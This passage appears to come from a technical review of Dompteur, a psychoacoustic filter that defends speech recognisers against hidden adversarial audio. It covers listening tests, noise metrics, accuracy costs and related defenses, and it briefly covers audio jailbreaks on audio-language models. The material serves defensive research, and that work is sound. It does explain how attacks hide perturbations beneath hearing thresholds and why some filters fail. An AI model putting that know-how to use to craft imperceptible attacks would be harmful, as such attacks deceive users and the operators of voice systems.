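Eisenhofer and colleagues concede that attacks using other recordings or target sentences might succeed even against very strict filtering, and they call for research into new attack strategies. Nobody outside the original team appears to have published an attack on Dompteur, although a little-known one may exist. This is only weak evidence that the defense is strong, because there is no sign that anyone has seriously tried to break it. The code, trained models and attack program have been public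 since 2021, so an outside researcher could test an attack that uses a smoother gradient without rebuilding the system.

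## Could listeners hear the perturbations?

The noise figures for Dompteur measure energy, which is only a rough guide to what people hear, so Eisenhofer and colleagues played their attacks to 355 listeners. At a margin of 12 dB, hardly anyone could have missed the noise. At a margin of 0, where the psychoacoustic filter deletes only inaudible sound, the published statistics don't show whether the attacks sounded any worse than hidden attacks on unmodified Kaldi.

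### How the listening test worked

In a MUSHRA test, people listen to several versions of the same recording and rate the quality of each from 0 (bad) to 100 (excellent). The unlabelled versions include the untouched original and a deliberately bad one called the anchor. A careful listener should rate the original highest and the anchor lowest.

Eisenhofer and colleagues prepared six sets, two each of speech, music and birdsong. Each set contained six versions of one recording:

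- the original
- an attack on unmodified Kaldi, using the 2018 hiding method
- three adaptive attacks on Dompteur, at margins of 0, 6 and 12 dB
- the anchor

The attacks all had the same target sentence, and all of them had succeeded.

The anchor had to resemble the attacks, because listeners could have picked out an unrelated noise too easily. The researchers took the noise from three of the attacks (presumably the three on Dompteur), scaled the three noises to equal energy, and added them to the original. They made the anchor's SNRseg at least 6 dB lower than that of any attack in the set, which corresponds to about four times the noise energy of the noisiest attack.

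The researchers recruited listeners on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and paid them 3 dollars for about 20 minutes. The listeners were 41.6 years old on average. They had to use a computer instead of a phone, but could choose headphones or loudspeakers. The researchers excluded anyone who failed to tell the anchor from the original. They don't report how many people failed, but their main analysis includes the figure 12,780, which equals 355 people times 36 ratings, so the 355 are probably those who passed.

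This check would have caught inattentive people and broken equipment, but not poor hearing, because the anchor was extremely noisy. The listeners' age may also have made the defense look slightly less effective. The range of audible frequencies shrinks with age, so a younger group might have noticed more.

### What the ratings show

The main analysis compared the variation between the six versions' average ratings with the variation among individual ratings of the same version. The F value was 8,335.61, and the probability of chance alone producing a value this large was below 0.001. The version accounted for 76.5% of all the variation in the ratings (η² = 0.765). Eisenhofer and colleagues concluded that Dompteur forces perturbations into the audible range.

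That conclusion doesn't follow from this test. A large F shows only that the six versions didn't all have the same average rating, and two of them, the original and the anchor, differ by design. Suppose listeners had heard nothing wrong with any of the attacks and rated them all 100 on average, like the original, but rated the anchor 0 on average. If individual ratings varied around those averages with a standard deviation of about 21 points, η² would still be 0.765.

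A second analysis gives better evidence. The researchers ran a separate regression for each type of sound, predicting the rating from the version while controlling for the listener's age, gender, first language and listening device. They report a single coefficient for the version, which implies that they numbered the versions in order, presumably from the original, through the attack on Kaldi and the three margins, to the anchor.

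| Type of sound | Coefficient for version | Variation explained | Coefficient for device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | −0.905 | 82.1% | 0.030 |
| Music | −0.871 | 76.1% | 0.008 (not significant) |
| Birdsong | −0.830 | 69.2% | 0.045 |

A coefficient of −1 would mean that ratings fell by the same amount from each version to the next and that all listeners agreed. If listeners had rated all four attacks alike, the order of the versions could have explained at most 71% of the variation, however they rated the original and the anchor. The values for speech and music exceed that limit. The 69% for birdsong doesn't, but listeners who rated the four attacks alike would have had to agree almost perfectly to produce it. The ratings must therefore have dropped somewhere between the attack on Kaldi and the attack at a margin of 12.

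The average ratings needn't have dropped at every step. For example, if the six averages were 100, 70, 70, 40, 20 and 0, the attack on Kaldi and the attack at a margin of 0 would be tied, yet the correlation between order and average rating would still be −0.99. One would have to compare those two attacks directly to find out whether the filter makes attacks more audible when it removes only inaudible sound. Eisenhofer and colleagues plot loudspeaker users' ratings for all six sets, but they list no averages and report no test of any pair.

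The comparison matters because the two attacks can be similarly noisy. Successful attacks on music at a margin of 0 were on average only 1.7 dB noisier than hidden attacks on Kaldi, although the two averages cover different recordings. The gap for speech was 5.4 dB. According to the paper's introduction, listeners could easily distinguish attacks on Dompteur from attacks on the baseline system. This is very plausible for a margin of 12, but the reported tests don't show it for a margin of 0.

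The choice of device made little difference. Headphone users gave slightly higher ratings for speech and birdsong. Eisenhofer and colleagues write that this held for all types of sound, but the difference for music was not significant in their regression. The regression coefficients average over all six versions, so they don't show whether headphones made the faintest perturbations easier to detect.

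### Many ratings, few recordings

The 12,780 ratings are not independent, because each person gave 36 of them and everyone rated the same 36 sound files. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025), a study of attacks on noise-removal software, warns that simple statistical tests underestimate the uncertainty when participants share samples. The regressions on Dompteur's ratings partly account for this by using standard errors that adjust for groups of related ratings.

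The overall result would hold under a much harsher correction. Even 36 independent ratings with the same η² would give an F of about 19.5, which would almost never occur by chance. The dependence among ratings matters more for small differences, such as a possible gap between the attack on Kaldi and the attack at a margin of 0. It also matters more for whether the results apply to other recordings, since adding listeners would only make the averages for these six recordings more precise.

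Eisenhofer and colleagues had very few recordings to choose from. Each set needed successful attacks on all four systems, and at a margin of 12 the attack had succeeded on only two recordings of speech, three of music and five of birdsong. They say they picked the recordings with the least noise at that margin, which should have favoured the attacker. But the two speech sets were probably the only ones available, unless the researchers made extra attacks for the listening test.

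The listening test also used unusual recordings, which were apparently easy to attack with or without the filter. The hiding attack on Kaldi had succeeded on only three of the 50 music recordings, and at least two of those must have been among the three successes at a margin of 12. That overlap would be very unlikely if the successes were unrelated.

If the speech sets were the two successes at a margin of 12, the perturbations had roughly 23 and 59 times the energy of the speech. Listeners were bound to hear them, so their ratings at this margin mostly confirm the measurements. The anchors would have been even noisier, with at least 90 times the energy of the speech.

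The ratings at margins of 0 and 6 are more informative, since a listener might miss some of that noise. But the test did not include a margin of 9, where the attack still succeeded on just over half of the speech recordings and the noise was not overwhelming. Someone choosing a setting would need to know how those attacks sound.

### Hearing a difference and noticing a noise

A MUSHRA test measures how good a sound is compared with other versions of it. The United Nations telecommunications agency ITU (2015), which publishes the standard for the test, describes it as suitable for "intermediate audio quality". A separate ITU standard, *Methods for the subjective assessment of small impairments in audio systems* (2015), covers flaws that people can't detect without strict control of the listening conditions. MUSHRA fits an attack at a margin of 12, but the second method would be more appropriate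 for hidden attacks on Kaldi and perhaps for attacks at a margin of 0.

Vadillo and Santana (2020), in *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples*, make the same point about earlier MUSHRA tests of adversarial audio. They also describe the ABX test, a simpler way to find out whether a difference is audible. A person hears the original and the altered recording, then one of the two again, and says which it was. People who can't hear the difference will be right about half the time.

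Even in an ABX test, listeners have more help than a victim would, because someone who hears an altered song in a café has no clean copy to compare it with. In the Dompteur study, listeners could switch between the original and the attacks, and the anchor contained an amplified mixture of the noise they had to judge. They may therefore have detected perturbations that they would have missed in a single recording.

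Faint noise can also seem less serious when other versions in the set are much noisier. When Qin and colleagues tested their own attacks on listeners, people in the first study reported noise in 19% of clean recordings. In the second study, where many of the altered recordings were obviously noisy, that figure fell to 6%, which the researchers attributed to the contrast. Dompteur's listeners heard very noisy versions in every set, so they too may have been lenient towards the quieter attacks. It is hard to say whether this outweighed the help they got from the original.

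A more direct test of Dompteur would be to play listeners one recording at a time and ask them whether it contains any noise. Including clean recordings would show how often people report noise that isn't there. Qin and colleagues asked this question in 2019 and said that, of their experiments, this one best represented how an attack would work in practice. Repeating the test at each margin would show at what point most people hear something, though not whether they would find it suspicious.

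### How audible were attacks on undefended recognisers?

Dompteur is worth its drawbacks only if attacks on it are more audible than attacks on an ordinary recogniser. Its benefit therefore depends on how well attackers could hide their perturbations without it. Two earlier studies tested this with listeners and got quite different results.

Qin and colleagues compared their hiding attack on Lingvo with the 2018 attack by Carlini and Wagner, which only limits the size of the change to the waveform. They recruited 80 listeners on Mechanical Turk, asked them to wear headphones, and removed three who failed simple control questions. Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi ran a similar comparison in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023), using a recogniser from the open-source toolkit SpeechBrain and 25 colleagues and friends as listeners.

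The table shows how often people thought a single recording contained noise or had been altered. Ettenhofer and colleagues asked whether the recording was clean, so their figures are the shares of people who answered no. Both teams also prepared attacks for playback through a loudspeaker by simulating the echoes of many rooms.

| Study and type of attack | Untouched recording | Attack without hiding | Attack with hiding |
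|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues, fed in directly | 19% | 66% | 23% |
| Ettenhofer and colleagues, fed in directly | 18% | 86% | 64% |
| Qin and colleagues, prepared for echoes | 6% | 100% | 83% |
| Ettenhofer and colleagues, prepared for echoes | 18% | 98% | 94% |

In every case, hiding the perturbation reduced the share of people who noticed something. It brought the attack close to an untouched recording only in the first row, where the difference of four percentage points was not statistically significant. Preparing an attack for echoes made it plainly audible in both studies, although Qin and colleagues had also designed theirs to be imperceptible.

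The first two rows are the fairer comparison for Dompteur, whose attacker also feeds the file directly to the recogniser. Their figures for hiding attacks differ widely, 23% against 64%. The two studies used different recognisers, recordings and hearing models. Unlike Qin and colleagues, Ettenhofer and colleagues did not treat every masker as a tone, so their model generally allows a stronger perturbation. Their study was also small. Each person judged two recordings of each type, so the 64% represents 32 of 50 answers. The online player also showed a small picture of the waveform, which might have revealed some of the attacks.

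People did better when they could compare the hiding attack with the original. Qin and colleagues played both clips and asked which sounded more natural. Listeners chose the original 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When asked whether the two clips were identical, 76% said yes, compared with 85% when both were the same file. Listeners also improved by about three percentage points in the second half of the experiment, so some of them were learning what to listen for.

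In the study by Ettenhofer and colleagues, 44% of listeners called the hiding attack identical to the original, compared with 90% for two copies of the original. But when they had to pick out the original from a pair that included the attack, 80% got it right. Apparently, some people who would report no difference can still hear one when they know it is there. The researchers asked the more revealing questions later to limit what listeners could learn from earlier ones, and this order may also explain part of the gap.

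The hidden attack on Kaldi that served as Dompteur's baseline was probably audible, at least next to the original. According to Vadillo and Santana, an earlier MUSHRA test of the 2018 hiding method gave the adversarial examples considerably lower scores than the clean recordings. If the baseline was audible, any version that listeners rate clearly below it must also be audible, which strengthens the evidence at high margins. But it would also mean that the filter makes attacks much more audible when listeners could already hear them next to the original, which is a smaller change than making inaudible attacks audible.

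The baseline may also understate the danger to an undefended recogniser, since it might be possible to hide an attack on Kaldi as well as Qin and colleagues hid theirs on Lingvo. Dompteur would then offer a greater benefit. But the same skill might also produce quieter attacks on Dompteur. Its listeners heard only perturbations from the original team's attack, so their ratings can't show how a better attack would sound.

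### Can a measurement replace listeners?

Listening tests are slow and expensive, so most of the evidence about Dompteur consists of SNRseg values. Eisenhofer and colleagues call SNRseg an approximation of perceived noise and say that it correlates with the listening test, but they give no correlation coefficient. In their sets, stricter filters generally went with more noise and lower ratings, so SNRseg and the ratings probably agree to some extent. It is less certain whether SNRseg also works for finer distinctions.

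In the study by Ettenhofer and colleagues, the ordinary signal-to-noise ratio failed to predict which of two attacks listeners would prefer. The hiding attack had an average ratio of 7.1 dB, compared with 22.7 dB for the attack without hiding, so it had about 37 times as much noise relative to the speech. Yet when listeners ranked four kinds of attack from best to worst, the hiding attack had an average rank of 1.18, and the attack without hiding 2.58.

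Timing matters too, because people notice noise more easily in the parts of a recording without speech. Vadillo and Santana asked 18 people to judge altered recordings of one-second spoken commands and concluded that the usual measures don't reliably reflect what listeners perceive. One common measure compares the loudest point of the perturbation with the loudest point of the recording. Their demonstration page, *On the Human Evaluation of Audio Adversarial Examples*, includes a perturbation that is 32 dB weaker than the recording by that measure but only 7 dB weaker in the parts without speech. Measurements of those parts agreed better with the listeners' judgements.

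SNRseg partly avoids this problem by averaging over segments, but it doesn't account for frequency, so it could still fail to reflect the change that the filter is supposed to cause at a margin of 0.

A larger study of music suggests that more elaborate measures don't easily solve this. In *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack*, Liu, Sang and colleagues (2025) had 200 volunteers rate how similar altered clips sounded to the originals, using 18,000 pairs. The researchers then compared the listeners' ranking of the pairs with the rankings from various measures, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order and 0 for no relationship.

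The signal-to-noise ratio scored only 0.18. The best existing measure, which compares the clips' representations inside a neural network trained on music, scored 0.35. In a second experiment, listeners chose which of two altered clips was closer to the original, and the same measure scored 0.44. PEMO-Q, which imitates human hearing, scored 0.31 on these choices, not much better than the signal-to-noise ratio at 0.26. A new model that Liu and colleagues trained for the purpose scored 0.65.

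These correlations probably understate how well SNRseg works for Dompteur. The music study's synthetic alterations included changes of pitch and speed as well as several kinds of noise. Playing a song slightly faster shifts the whole waveform, so the calculated "noise" can be as strong as the music even though the song still sounds much the same. Attacks on Dompteur, by contrast, all add a perturbation to an otherwise unchanged recording. *Parrot-Trained Adversarial Examples* (2023), a study of attacks on speaker recognition, found that perceived quality improved steadily as added noise became quieter, so an energy ratio can rank different amounts of the same kind of noise.

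A 20 dB difference in SNRseg between two attacks on the same recording is therefore more reliable than a 2 to 5 dB difference between attacks that distribute their noise differently, as in the comparison between unmodified Kaldi and Dompteur at a margin of 0.

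## What does the filter cost in recognition accuracy?

Dompteur makes attacks noisier but also makes more mistakes on ordinary speech. At a margin of 12 dB, the lowest that Eisenhofer and colleagues recommend against an attacker with full knowledge, it made about a third more errors than the best recogniser they trained without the psychoacoustic filter. They measured this on newspaper sentences read into a good microphone. Nobody seems to have published the loss of accuracy for harder speech or for newer recognisers.

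### Errors at each margin

The test sentences come from a 1992 competition run for the US government. NIST's *November 1992 ARPA Continuous Speech Recognition Benchmark Tests Corpora and Instructions* (1994) lists 333 of them, read by eight people. They contain 5,643 words in total, according to scoring results in a Kaldi mailing-list thread that Arnab (2013) answered, so one error adds about 0.018 percentage points to the WER.

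The table shows the error rate of the best of three networks at each setting, alongside the results of the adaptive attack. Eisenhofer and colleagues ran that attack only on networks with both filters. Where the psychoacoustic filter is off, the second column shows unmodified Kaldi and the third shows Kaldi with only the band-pass filter.

| Margin | WER without band-pass | WER with band-pass | Errors with band-pass | Successful attacks |
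|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter off | 5.90% | 5.55% | 313 | not tested |
| −3 dB | 6.06% | 5.83% | 329 | not tested |
| 0 dB | 6.50% | 6.10% | 344 | 50/50 |
| 3 dB | 6.68% | 6.13% | 346 | 50/50 |
| 6 dB | 6.72% | 6.45% | 364 | 46/50 |
| 9 dB | 6.75% | 6.68% | 377 | 27/50 |
| 12 dB | 7.62% | 7.37% | 416 | 2/50 |
| 13 dB | 7.76% | 7.74% | 437 | 2/50 |
| 14 dB | 8.05% | 7.83% | 442 | 0/50 |

The recommended margin of 12 lowered recognition accuracy by 1.82 percentage points compared with the band-pass filter alone. Dompteur made 103 more errors than with that filter alone, an increase of 33%, and 83 more than unmodified Kaldi, an increase of 25%. Over the 42 minutes of reading, Dompteur made about ten errors a minute and Kaldi about eight.

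Raising the margin from 9 to 12 dB adds 39 errors and cuts successful attacks from 27 to 2. Raising it to 14 dB adds another 26 errors and removes the last two successes, a difference that could easily be chance. A better attack might succeed more often at all of these margins.

A margin of 6 looks like a reasonable compromise for someone who cares mainly about making attacks audible. At that margin, attacks were about 10 dB noisier than on unmodified Kaldi, and Dompteur made only 31 more errors than Kaldi. Eisenhofer and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that a smaller margin would be enough if the attack had to travel from a loudspeaker to a microphone, which constrains the attacker.

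### Which differences could be chance?

The difference between 0 and 3 dB is two errors, which is far too few to be meaningful. A developer in Arnab's thread warned that Kaldi's results "aren't fully reproducible", because training uses random numbers and different computers generate them differently. Reporting the best of three networks reduces the influence of an unlucky run, but it makes every figure look slightly better than it should.

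The loss of accuracy at 12 dB is too large to dismiss as chance. When two recognisers transcribe the same words, chance typically shifts the gap between their error counts by about the square root of the number of words that only one of them gets wrong. This assumes that errors are independent, which is only roughly true with eight speakers. The network with the band-pass filter alone and the one at 12 dB made 729 errors in total. Even if they never got the same word wrong, the typical shift would be 27 errors, and the gap is 103.

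The benefit of the band-pass filter is less certain. With the psychoacoustic filter off, the network with the band-pass filter made 20 fewer errors than the one without it. If the two networks disagreed on 200 words, chance alone would typically shift that gap by 14. But the networks with the band-pass filter did better in all nine rows of the table, by an average of 0.26 percentage points, or about 15 errors. Eisenhofer and colleagues suggest that such a filter might help speech recognisers in general, but say this needs more research.

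### Narrower frequency bands

The 5.55% is also the lowest of 36 results. Eisenhofer and colleagues tried every combination of six lower and six upper cut-offs and appear to have chosen the best one by its score on the same 333 sentences, so the figure is probably partly due to luck.

| Lower cut-off | No upper cut-off | 7,000 Hz | 6,000 Hz | 5,000 Hz | 4,000 Hz | 3,000 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
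| None | 5.90% | 5.72% | 5.95% | 5.71% | 5.87% | 6.18% |
| 100 Hz | 6.06% | 5.65% | 5.64% | 5.69% | 5.72% | 6.04% |
| 200 Hz | 5.94% | 5.55% | 5.81% | 5.76% | 5.71% | 5.92% |
| 300 Hz | 6.10% | 5.90% | 6.17% | 5.94% | 6.01% | 6.40% |
| 400 Hz | 6.10% | 6.33% | 6.24% | 6.10% | 6.31% | 6.72% |
| 500 Hz | 6.52% | 6.50% | 6.36% | 6.33% | 6.49% | 7.09% |

Neighbouring cells often differ by 0.2 points for no apparent reason. In the top row, for example, the WER rises and then falls as the upper limit drops from 7,000 to 5,000 Hz. The broader pattern is clearer. Deleting everything above 3,000 Hz added only 16 errors, while deleting everything below 500 Hz added 35. Doing both added 67, bringing the WER to 7.09%.

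Limiting the recogniser to 500–3,000 Hz gives too little protection to justify the loss of accuracy. Attacks on it still succeeded on 12 of 20 recordings, with little extra noise. With the psychoacoustic filter at a margin of 9 and the wide band, attacks failed about as often but were much noisier, and the WER was lower, at 6.68%. The two attack experiments used different numbers of recordings and steps, but these differences are hardly large enough to reverse the comparison.

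### Speech that the test left out

People speak to voice assistants in their own words rather than reading from the *Wall Street Journal*, and they may be across the room from the microphone. Eisenhofer and colleagues report no accuracy figures for noisy rooms, distant microphones, foreign accents or children's voices. Some harder material was available. According to NIST, the recording sessions used a second microphone in addition to the close-talking one that Kaldi's standard recipe uses, and the same discs include recordings of journalists dictating spontaneously.

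Current recognisers still make more errors in such conditions, even without a psychoacoustic filter. *Hy ASR 3.0 Technical Report* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the Chinese company Tencent that gets 1.19% of words wrong on clearly read audiobooks, 5.84% on English speeches and 15.27% on a set with accented speakers. For meetings in Mandarin, its character error rate is 5.47% with a microphone near the speaker and 21.52% with one far away.

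The filter may make noisy speech harder to recognize. Background noise raises the hearing thresholds, just as a loud perturbation does, so the filter deletes more of the speech. Suppose a fan raises the threshold in one frequency bin to 30 dB, and a consonant brings the level there to 40 dB. A listener can hear the consonant, but with a margin of 12 dB the filter deletes everything in that bin up to 42 dB. Retraining can make the network better at handling gaps, but it can't restore the deleted speech.

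Quiet consonants such as "s" and "f" are a particular worry because they are weak compared with vowels and have much of their energy at high frequencies. The band-pass filter removes the part above 7,000 Hz, and a positive margin removes the faintest of the rest. The WER may not reflect all of this damage, because Kaldi's decoder uses patterns in which words tend to follow which, and can often fill in a plural whose "s" is missing. Those patterns would help less with an unfamiliar name or a one-word command. Eisenhofer and colleagues publish no breakdown of errors by speech sound or speaker, so one can't tell from their results which were affected most.

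A filter that has little effect on recognition of normal speech can still make recognition of quiet speech much worse. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a study of dictation software, compares two setups of Whisper on normal and whispered speech, one of which had a speech detector that discarded some of the audio before Whisper received it. Both setups had word error rates of 1.5% or less on normal speech. On whispers, the rate was 11.5% without the detector and 42.9% with it, and almost all of the errors with the detector were missing words. The detector is only loosely comparable to Dompteur, because it dropped stretches of sound instead of single frequencies, and Dompteur's thresholds depend on the other sounds in the recording.

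### Why retraining is harder now

Retraining Kaldi took little data and computing power, so Eisenhofer and colleagues could experiment with the margin. They tested 36 frequency bands, plus eight margins with and without the band-pass filter. At three networks for each setting, they must have trained 156. Each needed only 81 hours of speech, and the whole project ran on one server with four graphics cards.

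Developers of newer recognisers can't do that. Ai2, an American research institute, trained an open counterpart to Whisper on up to 680,000 hours of audio, about 8,400 times as much. *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026) says Alibaba used about 40 million hours for its recogniser's audio encoder alone, the part that turns sound into a form the language model can use. The developers then train the complete model on 3 trillion tokens (small units of text, sound or images) and fine-tune it for transcription. If they retrained the encoder on filtered speech, its output would change, and they might have to repeat the later stages too. An outside group that wanted to add the filter would usually have the finished weights but not the training data.

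The margin is also hard to change after training. Eisenhofer and colleagues trained a new network for each margin, so with their method, an operator who found that 12 dB reduced accuracy too much and wanted 9 dB would have to train another network.

Adapting an existing model, which Eisenhofer and colleagues left for later work, would take much less computation. A related defense gives an idea of the amount. In *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing*, Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026) continued training a spoken-dialogue model with 7 billion parameters while adding noise shaped by the hearing threshold. This took 3,118 hours of conversation and about five days on 32 H100 processors, or some 3,800 processor-hours. A company could afford that, but most university groups could not. Adapting a model to speech with pieces missing may be harder, however, because their method leaves the original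 speech in place under the noise.

### Has anyone tried the filter on newer models?

Nobody seems to have published a test of Dompteur's filter, with or without retraining, on Whisper, on another recogniser of similar size, or on a model that takes in both sound and text. Shamsaie and Modarressi compared their method with four other defenses, none of them a psychoacoustic filter. Several researchers have tried simpler processing on models they did not retrain. *I am bad* (2025) includes a band-pass filter as one way to degrade a recorded jailbreak, and *AudioJailbreak* (2025) covers MP3 and AAC compression.

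Wong and Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, put a filter that weakens high frequencies in front of the smallest English version of Whisper. The attack adds a short noise to the start of a recording to make Whisper output nothing. The filter worked best with a cut-off between 6,500 and 7,000 Hz, close to Dompteur's upper limit. However, the attacker didn't know about the filter, and Wong and Shen's metric is a poor measure of how much accuracy the filter loses. They subtracted the error rate on filtered clean speech from the error rate on filtered attacked speech. A filter that garbled clean speech would therefore shrink the difference and look like a better defense.

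In *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?* (2026), removing one low-frequency band from the perturbation lowered a jailbreak's success rate on Qwen2-Audio from 77% to 24%. A real filter would have to remove that band from the speech as well, possibly including the lowest frequencies of the voice. Here too, the researchers hadn't measured how this would affect recognition, so they advise against using such a filter.

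Dompteur's figures are hard to apply to a stronger recogniser. Kaldi's WER of 5.90% was weak for its time. Papers With Code 2's leaderboard *Speech Recognition on WSJ eval92* lists SpeechStew at 1.3% on the same test in April 2021. If a margin of 12 added a third more errors to SpeechStew, its WER would rise to 1.7%, which few users would notice. If it added 1.82 percentage points, the WER would rise to 3.1%, more than double the original. The published results don't show which is more likely.

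The script that Eisenhofer and colleagues released writes filtered sound files that any recogniser can transcribe, so one could first measure Whisper's accuracy at each margin without training anything. Accuracy would probably be lower than retraining could achieve, as it was for Kaldi. But if Whisper lost little accuracy on filtered speech, including speech from noisy rooms and distant microphones, its developers might not need to retrain it from scratch.

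## Do other defenses modelled on hearing show the same effect?

Nobody seems to have put Dompteur's filter in front of a newer recogniser, but Shah and Raj trained one with a closely related filter. Hidden attacks on their system also became noisier. Deleting masked sound accounted for about 5 dB of the increase, close to what Dompteur achieved at a margin of 0. Two years later, Shamsaie and Modarressi trained a spoken-dialogue model to ignore noise at the hearing threshold, without deleting any sound.

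### Two ways to copy the ear

A recogniser's features are the numbers it computes from a recording and passes to its neural network. The usual choice is the log mel spectrogram, which merges the frequency bins into a few dozen bands, narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, and takes the logarithm of each band's strength. *Cortical Features for Defense Against Adversarial Audio Attacks* (2021) proposes features modelled on the part of the brain that processes sound. The idea is that if a voice assistant's wake-word detector were tuned to speech as the brain is, an attacker would have to change the speech perceptibly to change the detector's output. Shah and Raj took a similar approach to full speech recognition and designed two sets of features, FreqMask and DoGSpec.

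FreqMask sets every bin below its masking threshold to zero, which corresponds to Dompteur with a margin of 0 and no band-pass filter. It then takes the cube root of what remains, which avoids Kaldi's problem with the logarithm of zero.

To save work, Shah and Raj skipped the search for maskers and let every bin mask its neighbours. This can delete sound that people hear. An example is an even hiss around 6,000 Hz, like that of an "s", in bins 40 Hz wide. Each bin's masking curve peaks about 11.5 dB below the bin's own level, but the formula adds up the curves of dozens of neighbouring bins, which raises the threshold to within about 2 dB of the hiss. Narrower bins would raise it further. Since a natural hiss varies from bin to bin, its weaker bins would fall below the threshold and be deleted, although a listener would hear the hiss plainly.

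DoGSpec, short for "difference of gammatones spectrogram", imitates lateral suppression instead of using a hearing threshold. In lateral suppression, the response to one frequency weakens when neighbouring frequencies are also present. Gammatone filters approximate the overlapping filters of the inner ear. Shah and Raj take one set of these filters, subtract a second set of wider filters, and rescale the result so that its positive weights add up to 1.

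A simplified filter with five neighbouring frequencies shows the effect:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow filter | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Wide filter | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Difference | −0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 | −0.15 |
| Rescaled | −0.50 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.17 | −0.50 |

A sound with a strength of 6 at the third frequency alone produces an output of 0.67 × 6, or 4. Adding sound with a strength of 4 at both the first and fifth frequencies subtracts 2 for each, which reduces the output to 0. A hiss of equal strength at all five frequencies also produces 0, because the weights of each original filter add up to 1 and their totals cancel. DoGSpec therefore responds mainly to peaks in the spectrum and only weakly to evenly spread sound. It needs no more computation than the standard features.

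### How much noisier the attacks became

Shah and Raj trained a separate Conformer network with 13 million parameters on each set of features, using 960 hours of audiobooks. They then attacked each network with Qin and colleagues' hiding method, which penalises but doesn't forbid any part of the perturbation above the hearing threshold. They used only ten recordings because the attack takes so much computation.

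The next table gives the average signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of the attacked recordings. The counts in the last column are calculated from the published error rates, assuming the attacker's ten sentences total 136 words, which fits those rates.

| Features | SNR | Attacker's words wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Log mel spectrogram (standard) | 21.3 dB | 9 |
| Log spectrogram, bins not merged | 15.0 dB | 5 |
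| Gammatone filters | 15.2 dB | 18 |
| FreqMask | 10.8 dB | 26 |
| Gammatone filters with masking | 10.1 dB | 10 |
| DoGSpec | 8.6 dB | 0 |

Attacks on FreqMask had 10.5 dB more noise than attacks on the standard features, or about 11 times the energy. Masking can't account for all of this increase, because FreqMask also leaves the bins unmerged. Attacks on the plain log spectrogram, which leaves the bins unmerged but has no masking, already had 6.3 dB more noise than attacks on the standard features.

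The two rows with gammatone filters differ only in the masking step, so they isolate its effect better. Masking lowered the SNR there by 5.1 dB. The adaptive attack on Dompteur at a margin of 0 was 2.4 to 5.4 dB noisier than attacks on unmodified Kaldi. The two teams measured noise differently, and ten recordings give only a rough average. Still, the results from two unlike recognisers both suggest that deleting only masked sound makes attacks moderately noisier. The much larger increases for Dompteur came from margins that also delete audible sound, and FreqMask has no such margin.

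DoGSpec did better than either masking filter. The attack still produced every target sentence exactly, but it needed about 19 times as much noise energy as it did against the standard features, which left an SNR of 8.6 dB. The gap was similar on a Branchformer, a larger network with 104 million parameters, where DoGSpec lowered the SNR from 25.1 to 13.6 dB.

Shah and Raj were suspicious of FreqMask's result because the attack got more of the attacker's words wrong than with any other features, yet didn't need the most noise. They suggest that the jumps at the masking threshold leave the attacker without useful gradients, as the jumps in Dompteur's mask may do. If so, a better attack could get more of the sentence right, perhaps with less noise. Combining masking with gammatone filters keeps the same jumps, but the attack made fewer mistakes than with gammatone filters alone, which doesn't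 fit this explanation well. With only ten recordings, one or two that were unusually hard to attack could produce either pattern.

DoGSpec is less open to this suspicion because it adds and subtracts strengths without cutting anything off at a threshold, and because the attack always reached its target. The 8.6 dB figure is still only an upper limit on the noise an attacker needs.

Shah and Raj expect an attack at 8.6 dB to be "very perceptible", but they didn't test this with listeners. The SNR alone can't show whether people would notice the attack. In the 2023 listening test by Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi, hidden attacks on a SpeechBrain recogniser averaged 7.1 dB, and people took them for clean recordings in about a third of cases. A more direct measure would be how far the perturbation rose above the hearing threshold. The attack computes this excess at every step for its penalty,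 so reporting it would have taken little extra work.

A second test used an untargeted attack that did not have to hide its noise and only had to cause errors within a fixed limit on total noise. DoGSpec lost the least accuracy, followed by the plain log spectrogram. FreqMask did worse than the plain log spectrogram, and adding masking to gammatone filters made little difference. One would expect masking to help little here if it only makes noise harder to hide.

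### What the new features cost

FreqMask also made more mistakes on ordinary speech. The next table covers clear audiobook recordings, harder recordings from the same collection, and a benchmark with many kinds of noise and distortion. The last column gives the rise in WER on the benchmark compared with clean speech. Shah and Raj gave the recogniser more help from a language model on the harder recordings, so the first two columns aren't comparable with each other.

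| Features | Clear speech | Harder speech | Rise in WER with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log mel spectrogram | 5.25% | 6.04% | 23.73 points |
| Log spectrogram | 4.66% | 5.82% | 21.93 points |
| Gammatone filters | 4.65% | 5.62% | 20.02 points |
| FreqMask | 5.71% | 7.85% | 26.75 points |
| Gammatone filters with masking | 5.02% | 6.32% | 22.21 points |
| DoGSpec | 5.27% | 6.17% | 21.03 points |

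On harder speech, FreqMask made 30% more errors than the standard features and 35% more than the plain log spectrogram. Masking raised the error rate in every column, with or without gammatone filters, though the increase was smaller with them. Eisenhofer and colleagues tested Dompteur only on clearly read sentences, so these results provide some of the missing evidence. They support the concern that noise raises the thresholds and causes the filter to delete speech people can still hear. The extra maskers in FreqMask probably make this worse, so Dompteur might lose less at a margin of 0, though it might lose more at the recommended margin of 12.

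On the Conformer, DoGSpec matched the standard features on clear speech and did better in noise. On the larger Branchformer, however, it raised WER from 4.78% to 5.21% on the harder audiobooks and from 7.52% to 8.21% on recorded talks. Noise also reduced the Branchformer's accuracy more with DoGSpec than with the standard features on both English collections and on Spanish audiobooks.

### Low-pass filters and detectors

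Around the time of Dompteur, several teams tried the simpler defense of removing or weakening high frequencies. The ear separates these less finely than low frequencies, which makes them a convenient place to hide a perturbation.

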